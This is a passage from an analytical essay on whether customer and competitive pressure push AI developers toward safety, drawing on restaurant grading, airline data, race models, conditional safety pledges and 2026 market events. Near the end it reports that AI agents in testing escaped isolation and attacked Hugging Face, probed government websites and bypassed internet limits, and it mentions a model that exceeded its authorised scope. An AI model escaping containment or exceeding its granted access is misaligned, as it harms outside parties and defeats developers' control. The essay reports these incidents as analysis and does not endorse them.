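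Anthropic's position looks like an attempt at mutual policing. A spokesperson said in September 2026 that the world would benefit if the industry adopted "a lawful, verifiable way to work together" on the pace of releases, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators (outside reviewers working inside the company) whether or not its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A developer in the example would likewise take cheap precautions alone and expensive ones only as part of an agreement. This doesn't show that Anthropic is motivated by fear of losing business, since a company that cared only about the public might also think it pointless to slow down alone.

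Even where mutual policing works, it still doesn't account for harm to outsiders, because the developers in the example are protecting $50 billion of their own business. They also lose business only over incidents that the public hears about, so a shared reputation gives rivals a reason to help one another hide incidents as well as improve safety.

### Restaurants and airlines

Restaurant hygiene is the best-known test of what happens when buyers suddenly learn how safe a product is. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants post a letter grade from their latest inspection in the window. An A meant a score of 90 to 100 and a B meant 80 to 89. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers did not see the scores.

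Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, using inspection records and confidential sales-tax data. Before restaurants had to display grade cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Once display was mandatory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7% at B-grade restaurants and fell by 1% at C-grade restaurants. Hygiene scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after allowing for changes in how inspectors marked.

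The revenue figures are good evidence that customers reward safety only when they can see it. It is less certain that the food became safer, because inspectors might have graded more generously once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money. Jin and Leslie addressed this with hospital records, which appeared to show that the cards had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined that result using hospital records from 1983 to 2009 instead of the original five years. They found that a huge salmonella outbreak, probably from a single egg ranch, had struck Southern California shortly before the cards arrived, and that illness was already falling as the outbreak ended. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and about 41% in neighbouring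 Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants. When they applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had also introduced cards in 1998, they found the same apparent effect.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the original finding. They showed that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen compared with central and northern California, but conceded that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that adding just two earlier years of data made the effect disappear.

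The critics have the stronger case, but they have not proved that the cards failed. Ho and colleagues admit that the improved methods could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most of the illness. They also did not challenge the findings on scores and revenue. Still, without the hospital result there is no independent evidence that the higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. New York City offers weaker support for grading. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that infections there fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began, but the timing does not prove that grading caused the decline.

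Airlines are a closer match for AI, since passengers can see the cabin but not the maintenance records. Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower profits tended to have higher accident rates, most clearly among the smaller airlines. This fits the theory of reputation as a bond, in which a company short of cash cares less about future sales. The correlation doesn't prove the theory, though, because bad management could cause both low profits and accidents. Either way, passengers' fear of crashing was not enough to make the less profitable airlines as safe as the more profitable ones, even though federal safety rules applied to all of them.

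If the airline pattern holds for AI, a developer's finances are a safety issue. Anthropic now has about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, by Mowshowitz's count. But it has promised to spend $475 billion on computing over the next decade, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to The New Republic. Its income depends on how much customers use its models, so a fall in demand could quickly put it under financial pressure.

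The table compares the cases. The entries for AI are judgements, and they would change if developers found a reliable way to measure catastrophic risk.

| Condition | Restaurants with grade cards | Airlines | AI: everyday faults | AI: catastrophic accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can observe safety | Yes, from the window | Mostly after something goes wrong | Often, through use | Hardly at all |
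| The harm falls on buyers | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Only a small share |
| A safer alternative exists | Usually nearby | On many routes | Often | Unclear, and switching barely protects the buyer |
| The penalty arrives in time | Yes, customers can avoid a bad grade | After one crash, but before the next | Usually | Only if customers act on early warnings |

### What standard disclosure would repair

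The success of the grade cards with customers has led people to want something similar for AI. *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) makes four proposals for using American securities law, which already requires publicly traded companies to report important risks. Companies that raise huge sums privately should have to report as listed companies do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, should define which AI incidents companies must report, including major failures and significant changes to safety guardrails. Companies should report these incidents promptly and describe their AI risk management every year. Finally, authorities should prosecute companies that mislead investors.

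These rules would give outsiders facts that companies now share only if they choose to. A duty to report changes to guardrails would be especially useful, because customers could learn of a weakened precaution before anything went wrong. But Strauss and O'Reilly would require companies to report what matters to investors, meaning effects on operations, customers and earnings. In the example of the $1 trillion accident, most of the harm falls outside all three. They also argue that stories of runaway superintelligence don't belong in corporate filings, but a year later Anthropic gave such stories considerable space in its own.

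The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus fills 93 of 335 pages, while the one in SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News. A customer cannot tell from these page counts whether Anthropic is more dangerous than SpaceX, more candid, or just has more lawyers. Restaurant letter grades are useful because the same inspectors grade every restaurant using the same list, whereas each company writes its own risk section.

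In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but leaves out its risks to everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti wants it to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would say, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He would draw on a register of 103 AI risks that he created, so he isn't a neutral judge of what the prospectus omits. His proposal would draw attention to harm to third parties, but it gives customers no new reason to pay for preventing that harm.

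If a trusted standard existed, careful developers might publish their safety grades voluntarily. The safest would publish first, customers would grow suspicious of those that hadn't, and the next safest would then publish too, until only the worst stayed silent. Some cities in Los Angeles County let restaurants choose whether to display their hygiene grade cards, and hygiene scores there rose by 3.9%, compared with 5.3% where display was compulsory. Jin and Leslie warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory. The county also inspected and graded every restaurant, whether or not it displayed its card, and no inspectorate does that for frontier AI.

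Any grade for AI safety would also need the right criteria. The Los Angeles inspectors took off five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches, which are easy to check and have a well-understood link to illness. Leslie doubted that grades would work everywhere. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were not ideal. An AI developer could likewise improve its results on the graded tests without becoming safer in other respects. It would be hard to discover that the criteria were wrong by comparing grades with disasters. Researchers still disagree about whether restaurant grades reduced illness in a county that recorded about 1,700 cases of salmonella a year, and there would be far fewer catastrophic AI accidents to count.

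Suppose all these problems were solved, and every user of the service with 100 million customers could read an accurate label. The label shows that a $10 safeguard prevents $50 of expected harm, $49 of which falls on other people. A user who cares only about her own safety will still not pay $10 to prevent $1 of expected harm to herself. The label would be more useful to people who can act on the harm to others, such as legislators, courts and insurers.

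## What does rivalry do to the safety a developer chooses?

A developer that takes extra precautions may finish its next model later than a careless rival. So even a developer that wants to avoid a disaster for its own sake may cut its precautions to keep up. Researchers study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide.

### A race between two teams

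In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

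A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a working AI first, the team values that at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is also roughly its chance of success, so overtaking is worth s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e. The follower therefore stays behind if

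s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. A level above Δ/e would give the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader raises its safety level to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. A leader with no lead takes no precautions.

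Armstrong and colleagues derive the same rule and calculate the overall danger for different numbers of teams and amounts of information. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
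| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Disaster is more likely with five teams than with two, partly because the best two of five are usually closer in capability. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

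In every column of the table, development is safest when teams don't know where they stand in the race. A team that knows a rival is close behind takes almost no precautions, and this outweighs the extra care of teams that know they are far ahead.

These results depend on precautions slowing development. If a precaution also improves the product, as when it stops an assistant from deleting files, the developer doesn't have to choose between safety and speed. The results also depend on enmity, which for a company is largely commercial. Companies mind losing more when the winner takes more of the market, so competition for customers can make the race more dangerous. The teams also count a disaster only as the loss of their own prize, so harm to outsiders doesn't affect their choices.

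Having fewer developers in a market could reduce some risks and increase others. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) accept that concentration could help developers take account of accidents and misuse, because competitive pressure may lead them to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. But concentration also gives customers less power to discipline developers, and a fault in one dominant model could spread through the whole economy. Vipra and Korinek suggest that governments may need to regulate the leading developers like public utilities.

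### When a disaster would ruin everyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a disaster large enough to ruin every competitor may not give developers a reason to slow down. If a rival is going to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, a developer suffers the same loss whoever goes first. The loss therefore doesn't affect the developer's choice, however large it is, and only the advantage of being first matters.

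That argument fails if one developer can reduce the danger by holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that can each change speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research.

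Whether the firms race or pace depends on how the risk compares with two thresholds. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is not stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing. Between the thresholds, either racing or pacing can be stable.

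In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced. But if only the leader paces, its payoff falls from 0.3448 to 0.3396. The loss is only 1.5%, but it is enough to keep a profit-maximising leader racing.

So firms may restrain themselves without any government, but only if they think the danger to their own profits is high enough.

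Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information than Armstrong and colleagues. If firms can hide their internal models until they deploy them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Between the two thresholds, pacing then lasts only if the delay before deployment is short. The conclusions differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching each other and can punish cheating by racing. This model is probably the better guide to frontier developers, who also make new decisions every few months.

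In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster rival labs would develop AI than they would under a common rule. His model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems until it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of every lab. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable, and keeps 5% for safety.

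A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger by more than the delay costs. With N labs, the reduction has to be at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the result is about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all the labs, it would be only 0.25%, because no lab would lose ground by waiting and the labs would together count the whole danger.

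| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, not forecasts. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at that speed. His model therefore can't prove that competition causes the race, but it does show that the labs' impatience and their disregard for the danger they pose to one another are not enough to explain such speed.

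His most useful result for policy concerns rules that require more safety work without limiting speed. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the labs would also raise the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%, diverting computing power from serving customers, and this would undo part of the benefit.

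Gan finds that if all labs immediately published every discovery about capability, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. He acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it also reaches foreign rivals.

### Adding customers to the race

Labs in Gan's model gain nothing from serving customers, so customers cannot reward the careful ones. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), by contrast, developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but a careless developer loses its whole share if customers find out.

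Suppose a careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival. It takes 60% of the market, instead of the 50% it would have if it were careful too. Carelessness then stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure is above one in six. If the developer moves three times as fast, it takes 75%, and the chance has to be above one in three. These calculations leave out the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first, both of which would raise the chance of exposure needed to deter carelessness. Reputation therefore has to be a stronger deterrent in a race, because a careless developer gains market share as well as saving money.

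Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, add regulators. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to follow the safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. Each group gradually copies whichever of its members are doing best. A developer gains from following the rules if

u × x × z > c,

where u is the penalty for breaking them, x is the share of users who adopt AI, z is the share of regulators who enforce the rules and c is the cost of compliance. For example, if the penalty is four times the cost and half of users adopt AI, more than half of regulators must enforce the rules.

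In the basic version of Alalawi and colleagues' model, regulators stop enforcing the rules because enforcement costs them money and brings them nothing, and developers then stop complying. A larger penalty doesn't help, because nobody imposes it. Two changes can help. Governments can reward regulators that catch offenders, which helps if the AI is not too risky for its users. Alternatively, users can check regulators' records and refuse AI when the regulator is lax. Regulators then enforce the rules, provided that this is not too expensive, because their funding depends on people using AI.

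In the second solution, customers make developers safer by disciplining the regulator. But this solution depends on tying regulators' income to the use of AI, and a regulator paid this way might also be reluctant to keep a popular product off the market. The users in the model care only about their own safety, so they would not punish a regulator for ignoring danger to others.

Users also need someone to tell them what regulators and developers are doing. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds to the game commentators who can investigate developers, acting as a "soft" form of regulation. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as a user's decision to check an AI system less often. It concludes that unless checking is easy, companies can shift more and more risk onto users.

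### What makes restraint possible

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, lists five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust one another to cooperate (high trust), they gain a lot if they all cooperate (shared upside), they lose a lot if none do (shared downside), each loses little if it is careful alone (low exposure), and each gains little by exploiting a careful rival (low advantage).

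An invented example shows how the conditions interact. Two developers each get 10 points if both are careful and 2 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 12. Each developer then does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival to be careful doesn't help. But if the lone careless developer gets only 9, being careful is better if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. If mutual carelessness also gives each only 0.5, that threshold falls to one-third.

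Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommend correcting false beliefs that get in the way of cooperation, such as the belief that developers can safely ignore the risks or that their interests conflict more than they do. This helps in the second version of the example, where a developer may be careless only because it underestimates its rival, but not in the first, where each developer already understands its position.

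There is little evidence about how real people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

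The experiment supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered. People facing a maximum risk of 90% made unsafe choices about as often as those facing 60%, and participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. In the full analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds by roughly 80 to 90% when the players were level and the participant had just played safe.

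The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. Being ahead made unsafe choices less likely after both players had chosen safely, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment cannot show how people would act if they risked a disaster for everyone.

### Promises that depend on rivals

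The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety policy for dangerous capabilities, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, point out that the chief executive can also reject the recommendations of the company's internal safety group. The board committee that oversees these decisions includes the chief executive. Coggins and colleagues studied what the policy permits, not how OpenAI has used it.

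Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the race model, where a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

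There is a reasonable case for making such promises conditional on what rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to race if the other firm does can help keep both firms pacing. A developer has less to gain from relaxing its safeguards if it knows its rivals will respond by relaxing theirs. But the threat deters only if rivals can observe one another's precautions, and carrying it out makes everyone less safe. If several developers make their promises conditional in this way, a single careless release could free all of them to lower their standards.

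Under the old pledge, Anthropic could still delay a release despite competitive pressure. In February 2025, safety staff warned Amodei that a model the company was about to release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might help people make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway. After almost a week, the team decided that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision "painful" because of the market pressure. The episode shows that a developer could resist the pressure for about a week, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the tests had confirmed the danger.

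### The pauses of 2026

Both companies held back much more in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused training of its latest models again in September. The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites, while the Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had bypassed limits on its internet access. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

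Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 30 November it announced that it had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company had also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

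The harm to Anthropic from the pretraining delay is hard to measure. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up about half of its lead. But during the delay the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, which offset some of the harm.

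Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay of its new model. This doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, because the shares had started trading only eleven days earlier, when prices often move a lot, and the essay announcing the delay also proposed legislation. It is also too early to know whether Anthropic will lose customers over the delay, because they won't miss the new model until rivals offer something better.

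Rivals have been quicker to endorse slowing down than to do it. Fudenberg and Koh recount that after Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but, as Gan notes, does not address speed. Reports of Anthropic's delay came out on the day of the announcement, too soon for a rival to have matched it. In Gan's main case, rivals don't respond to a small slowdown by one lab and only partly follow a large one.

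These pauses have more obvious causes than fear of losing customers. OpenAI's followed failures to control its own agents, which it had reasons to fix whether or not customers complained. Customers may have mattered more in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. A business does not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have shelved the model partly because it was a bad product.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because Amodei said no actual or suspected incident prompted it. He said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". It may also have wanted to influence the legislation he was proposing, or to start the race to the top that he describes. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, adds that Anthropic is sometimes forced into the right or the wrong decision in ways that are not obvious.

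Competition probably limited the precautions Anthropic was willing to take. The company will wait 14 days before it uses an advanced new model to help build the next one, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Reuters attributes the difference to pressure from investors to keep up with competitors. Amodei says that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to build its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

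## What have customers rewarded and punished so far?

Customers had several chances in 2025 and 2026 to reward or punish an AI developer over safety. But developers also released new models, cut prices and bought advertising in the same months, so a change in the number of customers rarely has a single explanation.

### The switch from ChatGPT to Claude

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded to be allowed to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", which could include surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei refused. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms with ties to foreign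 adversaries. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, replacing Anthropic on a deal worth up to $200 million.

Many ChatGPT users were angry, and some posted guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude. Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026) reports estimates from the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. ChatGPT's US downloads fell by 13% that day, while Claude's rose by 51%, and Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store. On Monday 2 March, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that day's totals at about 149,000 for Claude and 124,000 for ChatGPT, according to ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic's Pentagon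 Clash Draws Attention* (2026).

The 295% is the increase in uninstalls from Friday to Saturday, not the share of ChatGPT's users who deleted the app. Nearly four times as many people deleted it on Saturday as on Friday. If one user in a thousand deleted it on Friday, about four in a thousand did on Saturday, and the other 996 kept it. Lee does not give the actual number of uninstalls.

Lee compares the 295% with an average day-on-day change of 9% over the previous month. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) misreports that 9% as an "average daily churn of 9 per cent", but an app that lost 9% of its users every day would have about 6% of them left after a month.

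Comparisons over longer periods are more informative. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls were three times their average for the previous 30 days. They were still about three times the baseline in the second week of March, according to Mint's *AI app market shift?* (2026), so the protest lasted beyond the weekend. But it had little effect on how many people used ChatGPT. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13% on the Saturday and by 5% on the Sunday, but Lee found that it was only 2% lower than in the previous week, which suggests that much of the fall was the normal weekend dip. Worldwide, the number of daily users rose by 3% on the Monday.

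Claude's percentage gains look impressive partly because it started with few users. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) surveyed US adults the week before the dispute came to a head and found that 44% had used ChatGPT and 6% had used Claude.

### Did the shift last?

Claude kept growing for months, but its growth began before the boycott, and ChatGPT had started losing share even earlier. Apptopia, another analytics firm, publishes monthly estimates of the leading chatbot apps' shares of Americans' daily use. The table combines its figures for the first four months of 2026.

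| Month | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| February | 42% | about 4% | 15.3% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% | 13.5% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% | not given |

ChatGPT's share had already fallen from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, according to Apptopia's March brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). That is an average of 2.5 percentage points a month. In March, the first full month of the boycott, the share fell by 3.3 points, the same as in February. Apptopia's April brief adds that ChatGPT downloads rose by 8% in March. The decline in share did not speed up noticeably, as it should have if the boycott had driven away a large share of ChatGPT's users.

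Claude's share grew about two and a half times in March, but it had grown by roughly the same factor in February, and the dispute became front-page news only at the very end of that month. Earlier in February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before the advertisements appeared and stayed in the top ten afterwards. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* estimated that Claude was on course for about 5 million downloads in February, compared with about 1.2 million in a typical month of 2025. Apptopia's March brief attributed Claude's success largely to a better product and paid campaigns to get people to install it.

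I would not dismiss the boycott entirely on this evidence.

 Few apps more than double their share two months running, so the dispute may have prolonged a surge that would otherwise have faded.

Claude's gains then held up fairly well. Its share was 16.6% in July and 14.4% in August, although August downloads were 57% below their March high, according to Apptopia's September brief, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). The August share was still nearly ten times January's. ChatGPT lost share, but its monthly users worldwide rose from 1.05 billion in December to 1.11 billion in May, according to Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* (2026).

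Many of Claude's new users kept using ChatGPT. In May, 65.8% of people with Claude on their phones also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January, and Apptopia concluded in June that Claude was not taking mobile users from ChatGPT. But in July, Apptopia found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. In the three other pairs of apps it examined, people who tried a new chatbot then spent more time with the old one.

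Seema Shah, Sensor Tower's vice-president of insights, attributes Claude's growth over the first five months of the year mainly to demand from professionals, researchers and software developers, and gives the boycott little credit, according to Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market* (2026).

### What the boycotters objected to

The dispute was partly about safety. Amodei argued that frontier AI was not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Most people killed by such a weapon's mistakes would not be ChatGPT subscribers, so some customers seem to have acted out of concern for harm to others. This is encouraging for the argument that competition for customers can make developers choose safety.

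Customers had other motives too. Americans who feared domestic surveillance were worried partly about themselves. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that some boycotters also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political fund supporting Trump. App data cannot distinguish these people from those worried about weapons.

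It was also unclear which company was being more careful. Altman said OpenAI's contract also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that Anthropic had helped cause the problem by exaggerating what its models could do. Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development that same week, yet Claude still topped the App Store. Dropping the pledge mattered more for catastrophic risk than the Pentagon contract did, but it was harder to explain in a social media post.

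In response to the boycott, Altman admitted that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement, which he said "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and promised to work through the unresolved issues slowly and with technical safeguards. Customers thus got something close to the explanation that Bovens requires of an accountable actor. But the boycott probably cost OpenAI little money, since more than nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing.

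One very large customer, the US government, stopped buying from Anthropic because the company would not remove two restrictions, and gave the work to a competitor. Anthropic kept its restrictions, but a developer with less money or fewer other customers might have removed them. Pressure from customers makes developers safer only if the customers want safety, and the Pentagon wanted fewer limits than the people deleting ChatGPT did.

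### After the break-in at Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents were supposed to be isolated. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

This was a more direct test of whether customers punish unsafe development. The failure happened inside OpenAI during testing and harmed an outside company, and newspapers covered it widely, but OpenAI's business grew faster afterwards.

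Before the incident, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and OpenAI had said in March that it was making $2 billion a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). By August it had more than a billion weekly users and was earning at a rate of over $40 billion a year, or about $3.3 billion a month, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI's annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that revenue for July to September reached $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous three months.

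The user numbers come from OpenAI, and both later revenue figures come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. No auditor has publicly confirmed any of these figures, and a company raising money has a reason to let favorable numbers become public. But other evidence is consistent with them. The research firm Graphite estimated that people opened ChatGPT a record 61.35 billion times in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). OpenAI told investors in November that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of weekly users, were paying for ChatGPT, slightly more than in the spring quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

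Some of the growth may be due to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September. A customer who disliked the break-in might have stayed for a much better model. But Astra can't explain all of the growth, because the $40 billion rate was reported before it came out. Financial Express attributes that earlier growth partly to demand for coding software, and The Straits Times also mentions steep price cuts. Customers were buying more of OpenAI's agents in the months after other OpenAI agents had attacked a company.

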